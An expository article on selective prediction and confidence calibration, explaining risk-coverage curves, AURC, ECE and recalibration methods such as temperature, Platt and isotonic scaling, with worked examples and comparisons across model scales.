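# Selective prediction and confidence calibration as models scale

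## Two uses of a model's confidence

A machine-learning model that labels images or answers questions can return a confidence score with each answer. The score should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. It has two main uses. The first is selective prediction, in which the system answers only when the score reaches a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise. The second is to treat the score as the probability that the answer is correct. This is safe only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

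*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the two uses with a medical system and a self-driving car. The medical system traces the outlines of organs or tissue in a scan, a task called segmentation. It should handle the common, easy areas itself and refer unusual-looking ones to a radiologist, so that its accuracy on the areas it handles is extremely high. The confidence score doesn't have to be a probability for this to work. If doubtful areas get lower scores than safe ones, the hospital can find a threshold that sends the right areas to the radiologist, whether the scale runs from 0 to 1 or from 3 to 700.

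A person often cannot step in fast enough to help a self-driving car, so its planning software has to act at once on the pedestrian detector's output. The software must weigh the chance that the shape ahead is a person against the harm of braking hard for a shadow, so the value of the score matters. If detections with a score of 0.02 turn out to be pedestrians one time in five, software that treats 0.02 as the probability will brake far too seldom, however well the detector ranks its detections.

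### Ten answers

The invented answers below are enough to define the remaining terms.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | right |
| B | 0.96 | right |
| C | 0.92 | right |
| D | 0.88 | wrong |
| E | 0.86 | right |
| F | 0.70 | right |
| G | 0.65 | wrong |
| H | 0.60 | right |
| I | 0.55 | wrong |
| J | 0.50 | wrong |

The model is right six times out of ten, so its error rate is 40% if it answers everything. With a threshold of 0.60, answers A to H pass. Coverage, the share of inputs that the model answers, is then 80%. Selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, is 25%, because two of the eight (D and G) are wrong. With a threshold of 0.90, only A, B and C pass, so coverage drops to 30% and selective risk to zero, though three answers are far too few to show that the system is error-free.

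The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves, and the area under it, AURC, summarizes it in one number. The curve need not be smooth. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.88 admits D and raises selective risk from zero to 25%. Admitting E as well lowers it to 20%.

Abstaining helps here because the model's confidence partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. How well it does so is called discrimination. Three of the four mistakes are in the bottom four rows. The exception is D, which is wrong at 0.88 and ranks above three right answers. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

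Splitting the table in half and comparing confidence with accuracy in each group shows how well the model is calibrated. Answers A to E have an average confidence of 0.92, but only four of the five (80%) are right. Answers F to J average 0.60, and two of the five (40%) are right. The model is overconfident in both groups, by 12 percentage points in the first and 20 in the second. Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average of such gaps. Anyone who took these scores as probabilities would expect between seven and eight right answers out of ten and would get six. The hospital could work with this model, but the car could not, at least until someone recalibrated it by using labelled examples to adjust the scores to the observed accuracy.

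### Where the scores come from

An image classifier ends by computing one raw number for each class. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each raw number and dividing each result by the total. The usual confidence score is the largest of the outputs. For example, raw numbers of 4, 2 and 1 become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the first raw number rises from 4 to 5, its output rises to 0.94, so a modest change in the raw numbers can raise the confidence score considerably.

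Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but they do not necessarily match how often a model is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It mislabelled about 5% of the test images, and on those its largest softmax output averaged 80%. For a network that classified handwritten digits, the average on random noise was 91%. Yet right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the largest softmax output is a poor measure of confidence on its own but a good way to find likely mistakes.

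Language models offer more choices of confidence score. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives each token a probability. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) combine these probabilities into a score by taking their geometric mean. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the score is its cube root, 0.71. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long.

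Here 0.36 is the probability that the model writes exactly this string, not the probability that the string is true. If a correct answer has ten natural phrasings, the model may split that answer's probability among them, while a popular misconception with one fixed wording has all its probability on a single string. The 0.71 lies between 0 and 1 but is not the probability of any event.

Even the largest single-token probability needs checking. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested small Qwen3 models and found that this score had an ECE of 0.181 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.212 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Simple recalibration reduced the smaller model's ECE to between 0.014 and 0.032.

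Some commercial services do not reveal token probabilities. A user can instead ask the model how sure it is, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and the answer is called verbalized confidence. Models tend to favour a few round figures, although a reader will take the number for a probability. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to classify the sentiment of short texts and state its confidence. Across the dataset, the model gave eight different values, and it stated exactly 95% confidence in more than half of its answers.

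With so few distinct confidence values, a user has few thresholds to choose from. A user could reach 97.9% accuracy on the remaining texts by declining 23.6% of them all, but had to decline 39.7% to reach 98%, because no threshold gave a rate in between.

Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to a real probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how researchers trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to add a probability to each answer. The training target was the model's measured accuracy on groups of similar questions.

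People and language models express doubt more often in words such as "probably" or "might" than in numbers. A second model, the judge, can convert an answer's hedging into a number, but it is hard to decide which number each word should get. In one procedure, from *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a model wrote 20 sentences with each hedging expression. Three judge models then scored every sentence three times from 0 to 100, for up to 180 scores per expression. The judges were told to ignore the factual content, so the scores measure how confident a sentence sounds. Finding out whether answers that sound 70% sure are right 70% of the time requires a separate comparison with outcomes.

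The remaining source is agreement between samples. The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the same answer comes back. The share of samples that agree is a real frequency, but it measures the model's consistency, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew four samples, which allows at most four values for the share and takes about four times as much computation as one answer.

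A variant groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers scatter. With four samples and natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all four agree, 0.56 if one differs and 1.39 if all four differ. Low entropy indicates high confidence, but entropy can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. Such scores can only rank answers until someone fits a map from score to accuracy. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes judging them by how well they rank answers, with lower uncertainty expected to go with better answers on average, whatever the units.

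None of these sources gives, by definition, the probability that an answer is right. Softmax outputs and token probabilities are probabilities of a label or a string under the model. Stated numbers and judged hedges are only expressed on a probability scale, and entropy is not on that scale at all. Any of them may still rank answers well, but there is no settled ranking of the sources themselves. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists some studies that favour stated numbers, others that favour token probabilities, and others that favour agreement. It also shows that which source does best can change with the way of measuring, even when the answers stay the same. A comparison between a small and a large model therefore needs to use the same kind of score for both.

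### The reject option

Long before language models, engineers wanted machines that could decline to answer, an ability they called a reject option. C. K. Chow's 1957 study of printed character recognition gave the system a way to reject characters it should not try to name. A second paper followed in 1970, and Chow's rule for weighing errors against rejections is still in use. Both papers assumed that the designer knows the underlying probabilities exactly, which is rarely true.

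By the early 1990s, the trade-off between error and rejection was a routine part of testing. *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) used results from more than twenty-five organizations whose systems read handwritten digits. Each organization submitted confidence data with its classifications, which let Geist and Wilkinson fit a curve of error against rejection rate.

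El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) established the subject's current terms in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They define a selective classifier as a pair of functions (*f*, *g*), where *f* predicts a class and *g* is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of *g* over all inputs. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs, E[loss × *g*] / E[*g*]. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the ten answers at a threshold of 0.60 have a selective risk of 0.2 / 0.8, the same 25% as before.

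El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that a system can avoid all errors by abstaining if the true rule is one of a finite list of candidates. The system answers only where all the candidates that fit the training data agree, and the share of inputs it declines shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. For infinite families of rules, the guarantee can fail. They constructed a case with linear classifiers in which a system that must never err has to decline every input.

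Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied selective prediction to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They took a trained network, ranked a set of labelled examples by its largest softmax output, and searched for a threshold at which a statistical upper bound on the error fell below a target. On CIFAR-10, their network was about 93.5% accurate on the full test set. With a target of 1% error, it answered more than 78% of the test images. On the much larger ImageNet, they could guarantee 2% error with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the labelled ones. The softmax outputs don't have to be probabilities, since Geifman and El-Yaniv noted that a coherent ranking was enough for their purpose.

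That assumption about new images matters because models make mistakes for different reasons. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity from novelty. In cases of ambiguity, the model has not captured the true relation between inputs and answers, for instance because the classes overlap. In cases of novelty, the input is unlike anything in the training data. A score computed from the model's own output is suited to ambiguity. For novelty, engineers often put a separate filter in front of the model.

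Language models have further reasons to decline to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues) includes questions that nobody could answer and requests that would cause harm. A model should refuse harmful requests however sure it is of its answer. Still, *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that confidence often determines whether a system accepts an answer, sends it for review or generates another.

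Many organisations that rely on such scores will eventually replace a model with a larger one. Scale here means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, and the models that Tao and colleagues compared range from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. Larger models generally get more answers right, and this alone can improve a confidence measure. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that calibration error tends to fall as language models grow, but called the result concerning because the gains seemed to come mainly from higher accuracy and not from confidence that matched it better. The question is whether larger models are better both at ranking doubtful cases below safe ones, which the hospital needs, and at giving confidence scores close to the observed frequencies, which the car needs.

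## Why good ranking and good calibration are separate properties

Selective prediction uses only the order of the confidence scores, while calibration depends on their values. Subtracting 0.16 from the score of each of the ten answers above keeps their order but lowers the average confidence from 0.76 to 0.60, which is the share of answers that are right. The average is now 0.76 for answers A to E, which are 80% accurate, and 0.44 for F to J, which are 40% accurate. ECE over these two groups falls from 0.16 to 0.04.

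The order of the answers has not changed, and D, which is wrong, still ranks above three right answers. A threshold of 0.44 now passes answers A to H, as 0.60 did before, so coverage is still 80% and selective risk is still 25%. Calibration is four times better, but the system abstains exactly as well as before. The operator has to lower the threshold along with the scores, because at 0.60 only A to E would now pass, giving 50% coverage and 20% selective risk.

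### Two extreme cases

Ding and colleagues constructed two cases to show how much the two properties can differ. In one, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and gets half of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, because its accuracy matches the only confidence level it uses. But the score is useless for deciding when to abstain, because any threshold up to 0.5 accepts every answer and any higher threshold accepts none. AUROC is 0.5, since every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie.

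In the other case, a model gives a confidence of 1 to every right answer and 0.9 to every wrong one. A threshold of 0.95 separates them perfectly, so the ranking is perfect, but the model is miscalibrated because none of the answers at 0.9 are right. ECE weights the gap at each confidence level by the share of answers there. The gap is 0 for the right answers and 0.9 for the wrong ones, so if *w* is the share of wrong answers, the ECE is 0.9*w*. Ding and colleagues put the ECE of this model "as high as 0.9", but it approaches that only when almost all the answers are wrong. With half of them wrong it is 0.45, and with 5% wrong it is 0.045, which looks like good calibration. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap at any one level, is 0.9 for any *w* above 0.

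*What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two hypothetical models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B is right only 40% of the time and gives its right predictions a confidence of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.4. This ranks them perfectly, for an AUROC of 1, but its ECE is 0.4. An investor who can pass on trades could follow model B only when its confidence is 0.6, which covers 40% of the stocks, and never be wrong. Every trade based on model A would have a 5% chance of being wrong. An investor who has to take a position on every stock should choose model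 A.

### Whether one has to be traded for the other

Ding and colleagues also proved that a score can have both perfect ranking and perfect calibration only if it is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. Ranking is perfect when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. If a perfectly calibrated score gives some answers 0.7, then 70% of those answers are right and 30% are wrong. These right and wrong answers share a score, so the ranking is not perfect. The same argument applies to any value strictly between 0 and 1, so a score that is perfect in both respects can take only the values 0 and 1. Calibration then requires every answer at 1 to be right and every answer at 0 to be wrong. Conversely, any score that meets this condition is perfect in both respects.

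The proposition rules out perfection in both respects for any realistic model. They inferred from this that a model with limited learning capability faces a trade-off, and that developers should optimize it for one use or the other. That doesn't follow, because an imperfect score may still be able to improve in one respect without getting worse in the other. In their own example, where the scores are 0.9 and 1, changing every 0.9 to 0 keeps the order the same and reduces ECE to zero.

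A developer can recalibrate any set of scores by replacing each score with the share of answers at that score that are right. The new scores are perfectly calibrated by construction. If accuracy rises with the original score, they also keep the original order, so calibration can go from poor to perfect without changing the ranking. In practice, the developer has to estimate the shares from a limited number of labelled examples, so the new scores are only approximately calibrated.

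Adjusting the scores of a model that gives 0.5 to everything cannot produce a ranking, because a function of a constant is also constant. A developer with labelled examples can calibrate a score that already ranks well, but cannot make a calibrated score rank well just by adjusting it.

Dey and colleagues give an example in which the missing information would be easy to find. A model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and 80% of the answers are right. The other 20% are all wrong because the model confused minutes with hours. Lowering every confidence to 0.8 makes the calibration perfect, but the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) falls only from 0.17 to 0.16. Confidence that varied with the kind of question could remove the remaining 0.16.

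Their general formula splits this squared error into three terms:

E[(*Y* − *τ*(*P*))²] = *N* + *I* + E[(*τ*(*P*) − *q*(*P*))²]

Here *Y* is the outcome, *P* the original score, *τ* the adjustment and *q*(*P*) the accuracy at that score. *N* is the variation in outcomes that is unpredictable from the available information, and *I* is the variation that is predictable from that information but not from the score. Only the last term depends on *τ*. In the example, *N* is 0, *I* is 0.16, and recalibration removes the other 0.01. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) also concludes, for a wider family of error measures, that recalibration can reduce only the mismatch between scores and observed frequencies.

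*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) divides a classifier's loss into calibration error and refinement error, the part that remains after ideal recalibration. The two reach their lowest points at different times during training. Once a network separates its training examples well, it has to make very confident predictions to keep its calibration error on those examples small. Stopping when total loss on held-out data is lowest is a compromise between the two errors. The paper proposes stopping when refinement error is lowest and recalibrating afterwards.

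Training methods that aim for calibration can make the ranking worse. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) tested several of them on image classifiers. They lowered calibration error in most settings but also weakened refinement to varying degrees. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets slightly below full certainty, weakened it most. This trade-off comes from the training method, and a developer could avoid it by recalibrating the finished model instead.

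### Why an increasing adjustment leaves the curve unchanged

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that no strictly increasing adjustment to a system's confidence scores can change what the system achieves by abstaining. An adjustment is strictly increasing if it always gives a higher score a higher new value, as subtracting 0.16 from every score does.

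The proof compares the sets of answers that different thresholds accept. Suppose a threshold *t* on the adjusted scores accepts at least one answer, and let *s* be the lowest original score among the accepted answers. Every accepted answer then has an original score of at least *s*. Any answer with an original score of at least *s* also has an adjusted score of at least *g*(*s*), which is at least *t*, so *t* accepts it. A threshold of *s* on the original scores therefore accepts exactly the same answers as *t* does on the adjusted scores. Conversely, any threshold *s* on the original scores accepts the same answers as *g*(*s*) does on the adjusted scores.

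Coverage and selective risk depend only on which answers the system accepts, so the original and adjusted scores allow the same combinations of the two and give the same risk–coverage curve. AUROC doesn't change either, because it depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher score.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), which compares confidence scores for language models that call external software, notes that recalibration changes where to put the threshold but cannot change which score is better for deciding when to abstain. Likewise, if a larger model ranks its answers worse than a smaller one does, applying an increasing function to its final scores will not improve the ranking.

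### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

Temperature scaling is a common method of recalibration with a single parameter, the temperature *T*. It converts a confidence score *c* to odds, *c*/(1 − *c*), raises the odds to the power 1/*T*, and converts the result back to a probability. At a temperature of 2, for example, a confidence of 0.9 has odds of 9, whose square root is 3, so it becomes 0.75. A confidence of 0.5 has odds of 1, so it doesn't change. Temperatures above 1 move other scores towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move them away from it. The adjustment is strictly increasing at every temperature, so it preserves the ranking of the scores.

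For a classifier with many classes, developers usually divide all the raw numbers by the temperature *T* before the softmax. With two classes, the result is the same. Dividing by *T* never changes the predicted class, because the largest raw number remains the largest. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this method was often the most effective of those tested. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) notes that the statistician David Cox used the same parameter in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated.

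To choose *T*, a developer sets aside labelled examples and usually picks the value that minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Mattei and Loureiro show that this is an easy optimization problem with one exception. If the model gets every set-aside example right, the best temperature is zero, which gives every prediction a confidence of 1. An overconfident model that happens to make no mistakes on a small set would therefore become even more overconfident. They suggest requiring *T* to be at least 1 as a simple safeguard.

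Platt scaling raises the odds to a power *a*, the slope, and then multiplies them by e^*b*, where *b* is the bias. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) explains that finding *a* and *b* means fitting a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. With a slope of 0.5 and a bias that divides the odds by 3, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.50 and a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.25. If the slope is positive, the adjustment is strictly increasing, so it preserves the ranking. The slope could be negative if wrong answers tended to have higher scores than right ones, and the adjustment would then reverse the ranking.

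Isotonic scaling assumes no particular formula. It fits the step function with the smallest squared error against the outcomes, provided the function never decreases as the score rises. On the ten answers, it gives 1 to A, B and C, 0.67 to D, E and F, 0.5 to G and H, and 0 to I and J. D, E and F share a value because D is wrong but ranks above E and F, which are right, and the method can only average answers where accuracy falls as confidence rises.

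The scores now match the accuracy of the ten answers perfectly, as expected on the data used for fitting. But the ten distinct scores have become four, so the operator can no longer choose a coverage of 50%. AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.90 because three wrongly ordered pairs are now ties, which count half. The invariance proof does not apply to this adjustment because it is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing.

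Isotonic scaling can remove most of the distinct confidence levels. Shen asked eleven small language models to state their confidence on two multiple-choice tests. Across the 22 combinations of model and test, isotonic scaling reduced the number of distinct levels from 20.2 to 5.3 on average. In the worst cases only one level remained, so the user had to answer everything or nothing. Platt scaling had a positive slope in all 22 combinations, so it kept every level.

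### When temperature scaling cannot work

Temperature scaling sometimes cannot calibrate a very overconfident model. Shen proves that temperature scaling of a single score must fail if every confidence is above one half and accuracy is below one half. Temperature scaling raises the odds of each confidence to a positive power. A confidence above one half has odds above 1, which stay above 1 when raised to any positive power. Every adjusted confidence is therefore still above one half, so the average confidence remains higher than the accuracy.

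The rest of the proof uses the fact that ECE is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy. ECE averages the sizes of the gaps in the separate bins, whereas in the overall difference a positive gap in one bin can cancel a negative gap in another. Therefore

ECE ≥ average adjusted confidence − accuracy > 0.5 − accuracy.

If a model is right 30% of the time and always states a confidence above 0.5, its ECE will exceed 0.20 at every temperature.

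Shen's small models often came close to this limit. In eight of the 22 combinations, the best temperature was 100, the top of the range Shen searched, and the remaining ECE was 0.2 to 3 percentage points above the floor of 0.5 minus accuracy. For example, the smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 22.4% of the questions correctly in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its floor was therefore 0.276, and temperature scaling brought its ECE down to 0.283. Platt scaling brought the ECE down to 0.060, because its bias term can move confidence below 0.5.

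Good calibration did not make these models better at abstaining. On a test of school science questions, Platt scaling reduced the smallest Gemma 3 model's ECE from 0.687 to 0.030, while temperature scaling got it no lower than 0.262. But the model's AUROC was 0.516, barely better than chance, and Platt scaling could not change that. The recalibrated model was close to a real example of the model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, except that it was right about a quarter of the time.

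The floor of one half applies when temperature scaling adjusts a single number. If a developer instead divides the raw numbers for all four answer options by a very high temperature before the softmax, the resulting probabilities become nearly equal, and the largest can fall almost to 0.25. Access to a language model's probabilities for all four options may therefore allow a correction that its stated confidence does not.

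### Why temperature scaling sometimes improves the ranking

Galil and colleagues applied temperature scaling to 523 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This usually improved both calibration and AUROC. The improvement in AUROC seems to contradict the invariance proof.

The proof covers any strictly increasing function of the final score. Softmax temperature scaling is not a function of the final score, because it works on all 1,000 raw numbers. The largest output depends on how far each rival class is below the top one:

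confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−*d*/*T*))

The sum runs over the rival classes, and *d* is the difference between the top raw number and the rival's. Two inputs can have similar confidence even though one has a single close rival and the other has many distant ones. Changing the temperature affects them differently.

| Rivals to the top class | Confidence at *T* = 2 | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 0.5 |
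|---|---|---|---|
| One, 1 below | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Ten, each 3 below | 0.309 | 0.668 | 0.976 |

At a temperature of 1, the input with one close rival class has the higher confidence. At 0.5, the input with ten distant rivals has the higher confidence, because those rivals now receive little probability. The order reverses at about 0.87. With only two classes, each input has a single rival, so changing the temperature cannot reverse the order of two inputs.

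The formula shows that reordering is possible, but not that the new order will be better. Galil and colleagues found that models that gained in AUROC tended to have a fitted temperature below 1. When the fitted temperature was above 1, AUROC was more likely to fall than to rise. Better ranking did not always come with better calibration. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of some models because the fitting minimizes cross-entropy, not ECE.

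*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tested more than 20 ways of computing a confidence score from the raw outputs of 84 ImageNet classifiers. It found that the models easiest to improve were underconfident ones, for which a fitted temperature would normally be below 1. After tuning, models of similar accuracy ranked their answers about equally well, including some that had ranked them very poorly before. The raw outputs of those models evidently held useful information about likely mistakes that the usual softmax score had lost.

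Two inputs change places when the temperature passes the point where their confidences are equal, and their order stays reversed at every temperature beyond it. In the table, the input with ten rivals ranks first at any temperature below 0.87. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) regards this effect as minor, arguing that very few inputs can change places because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That does not follow, since a pair stays reversed after the crossing point. The number of pairs that change places between a temperature of 1 and the fitted value has to be measured.

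Their own measurements did show little effect, on networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The two findings are compatible because networks are more often overconfident than underconfident, and an overconfident network needs a temperature above 1, where Galil and colleagues saw little benefit. So temperature scaling may improve an image classifier's ranking, but a developer has to compare AUROC before and after scaling to find out.

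The order can also change in language models, where many confidence scores combine the probabilities of several tokens. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* points out that rescaling the raw numbers for each token before combining the probabilities can reorder answers of different lengths. Suppose that each token has only one plausible alternative and that the score is the product of the token probabilities. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.70 scores 0.70, and a three-token answer with a probability of 0.90 for each token scores 0.73. At a temperature of 2, the short answer scores 0.60 and the long one 0.42, which reverses their order. A verbalized confidence is a single number, so temperature scaling cannot reorder answers ranked by it.

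### The gap to a perfect ranker

Rabanser and Papernot measure how well a system abstains by comparing it with a perfect ranker, which gives the same answers but accepts all the right ones before any wrong one. If the system's accuracy at full coverage is *a*, the perfect ranker accepts no wrong answers up to a coverage of *a*. At any higher coverage *c*, it has accepted all the right answers, so its accuracy is *a*/*c*. The selective-classification gap at a given coverage is the perfect ranker's accuracy minus the system's.

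For the ten answers, *a* is 0.6. At 50% coverage, a perfect ranker would accept five right answers. Ranking by the actual scores accepts A to E, of which four are right, so the gap in accuracy is 20 percentage points. At 80% coverage the gap is zero, because both rankings accept two wrong answers, the fewest possible.

They show that the gap can be no larger than the sum of five parts:

| Part | Meaning | What can reduce it |
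|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The input does not settle the correct answer | Little, apart from cleaner or repeated labels |
| Approximation error | Accuracy lost compared with the best possible classifier | A more capable model |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | Scores that use more information |
| Statistical noise | Chance variation in a limited test set | More test data |
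| Optimization and shift | Imperfect training, or new data unlike the training data | Better training, adaptation to the new data |

At 50% coverage, the model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 can only choose at random which answers to keep, so it is right half the time and the gap is 50 points. Whether a better score could close that gap depends on its cause. If the task is to predict tosses of a fair coin, the whole gap is Bayes noise and no score could reduce it. But if the model is right on every short question and wrong on every long one, the gap is ranking error, and a score based on question length would close it.

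The sum is an upper limit on the gap and can exceed it. If a better classifier could answer the long questions, the model's failures on them also count as approximation error, and the parts add up to more than 50 points. Rabanser and Papernot note that a more capable model often has both lower approximation error and lower ranking error, which makes it hard to attribute an improvement to one of them.

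They compared four scores on each of three image networks, measuring the gap by its area over all coverages. Temperature scaling consistently reduced ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which changes uncertain labels as training proceeds, slightly improved both. Ensembles, which average the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points, reduced the gap most. Averaging can separate two inputs that a single network would score alike if the networks agree on one and disagree on the other. In a smaller test on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, temperature scaling again lowered ECE without narrowing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both.

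An ensemble can also change the answers themselves, so better ranking does not fully explain its smaller gap. In a more direct test of the scores, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If this network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence score omits useful information. On CIFAR-10, the network was almost no better than the confidence score. On CIFAR-100, it was considerably better than the ordinary softmax score, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly better than the ensemble's score.

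Rabanser and Papernot also advise against some popular recalibration methods. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in an interval with one value, which erases the order within the interval. Vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling adjust the model's raw outputs separately for each class. They can change the order, but earlier work that Rabanser and Papernot cited found that this consistently lowered AUROC.

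*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that extra information helps, because its method doesn't change the model's answers. They trained a simple linear model to predict a language model's mistakes from its largest softmax output and from measurements of how its internal state changes from layer to layer. Across nine language models and five multiple-choice tasks, the new score had a lower AURC than the softmax output in 41 of the 45 combinations, and in the other four it was worse by at most 0.002. In the best case, Llama-3.2-3B on a test of general knowledge, AURC fell from 0.505 to 0.287. All of the improvement came from the order in which the system accepted the answers.

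This kind of score requires access to the model's internal state and labelled examples, so users of a service that returns only text can't compute it. The system also has to use the new score directly. Dey and colleagues found that the gains from a richer predictor can disappear if a developer uses it only to fit a new map from the old score.

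## Measuring how well a model abstains

For a fixed set of answers, the order of the confidence scores determines the whole risk–coverage curve. A larger model changes both the answers and the order, so its curve can improve because the model makes fewer mistakes or because it ranks its mistakes lower in confidence. The common abstention metrics weight these two improvements differently and sometimes rank the same two models in opposite orders.

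### From sorted answers to a curve

To draw the curve, an evaluator needs labelled test questions that played no part in training the model or fitting its scores. The evaluator sorts the model's answers from the highest confidence to the lowest, then goes down the list counting errors. The number of errors so far, divided by the number of answers so far, is the selective risk at that coverage. The ten answers used earlier give these values:

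| Last answer accepted | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| D | 40% | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| E | 50% | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| F | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 10% |
| G | 70% | 2 | 28.6% | 20% |
| H | 80% | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| I | 90% | 3 | 33.3% | 30% |
| J | 100% | 4 | 40% | 40% |

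Plotting the fourth column against the second gives the risk–coverage curve. One of the metrics below uses the last column, which divides by all the inputs instead of only the accepted ones.

When two answers have the same score, no threshold can separate them, but a sorted list still has to put one first. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) orders tied answers at random. Leaving them in file order makes the curve look better than it should if the file happens to begin with the easy questions. The order of tied answers can matter a great deal for verbalized confidence, where a model may give half of its answers the same score.

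The curve is usually smoother on a large test set. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) plotted one in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* for a network that classified 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-100. The network's error rate was about 29% when it classified every photograph and about 6% when it classified only the half it was most confident about.

### Risk at a fixed coverage, coverage at a required accuracy

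The simplest metrics are single points on the curve. Risk at a fixed coverage is useful when an operator's reviewers can handle a known share of the cases. If the hospital's radiologists can review 20% of the scans, the system has to cover the other 80%, and its selective risk at that coverage is 25% in the example.

Coverage at a required accuracy is the largest coverage at which the accepted answers are still accurate enough. It suits an operator who has to meet a standard. If the required accuracy is 80%, coverage in the example is 60%, since five of the six answers from A to F are right. The evaluator should search from the bottom of the table upwards, because someone searching from the top would stop at D, where accuracy drops to 75%, and miss that it recovers at E.

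Both metrics have a direct practical meaning, but they depend on a small part of the curve. If the required accuracy is 99%, a system that accepts 500 answers can make at most five errors, so one mislabelled test question can change the result noticeably. An operator also learns little from either metric about how the system would perform under other requirements. When the operator knows only the range of coverage needed, Galil and colleagues suggest averaging the selective risk over that range. In the example, the average selective risk between 50% and 80% coverage is 22.6%.

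### AURC and excess AURC

AURC averages the selective risk over all coverages. If *R*ₖ is the selective risk of the *k* most confident answers out of *n*, then

AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*.

The ten values in the table add up to 1.886, so their average, the AURC, is 0.189. This is the average selective risk of a system whose coverage is equally likely to be 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

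Errors near the top of the list raise AURC far more than errors near the bottom, because an error counts at its own rank and at every later one. An error at rank *t* adds (1/*t* + 1/(*t* + 1) + … + 1/*n*) / *n*. Answer D, at rank 4, adds 0.110, which is 58% of the total. Answer J, at rank 10, adds 0.010.

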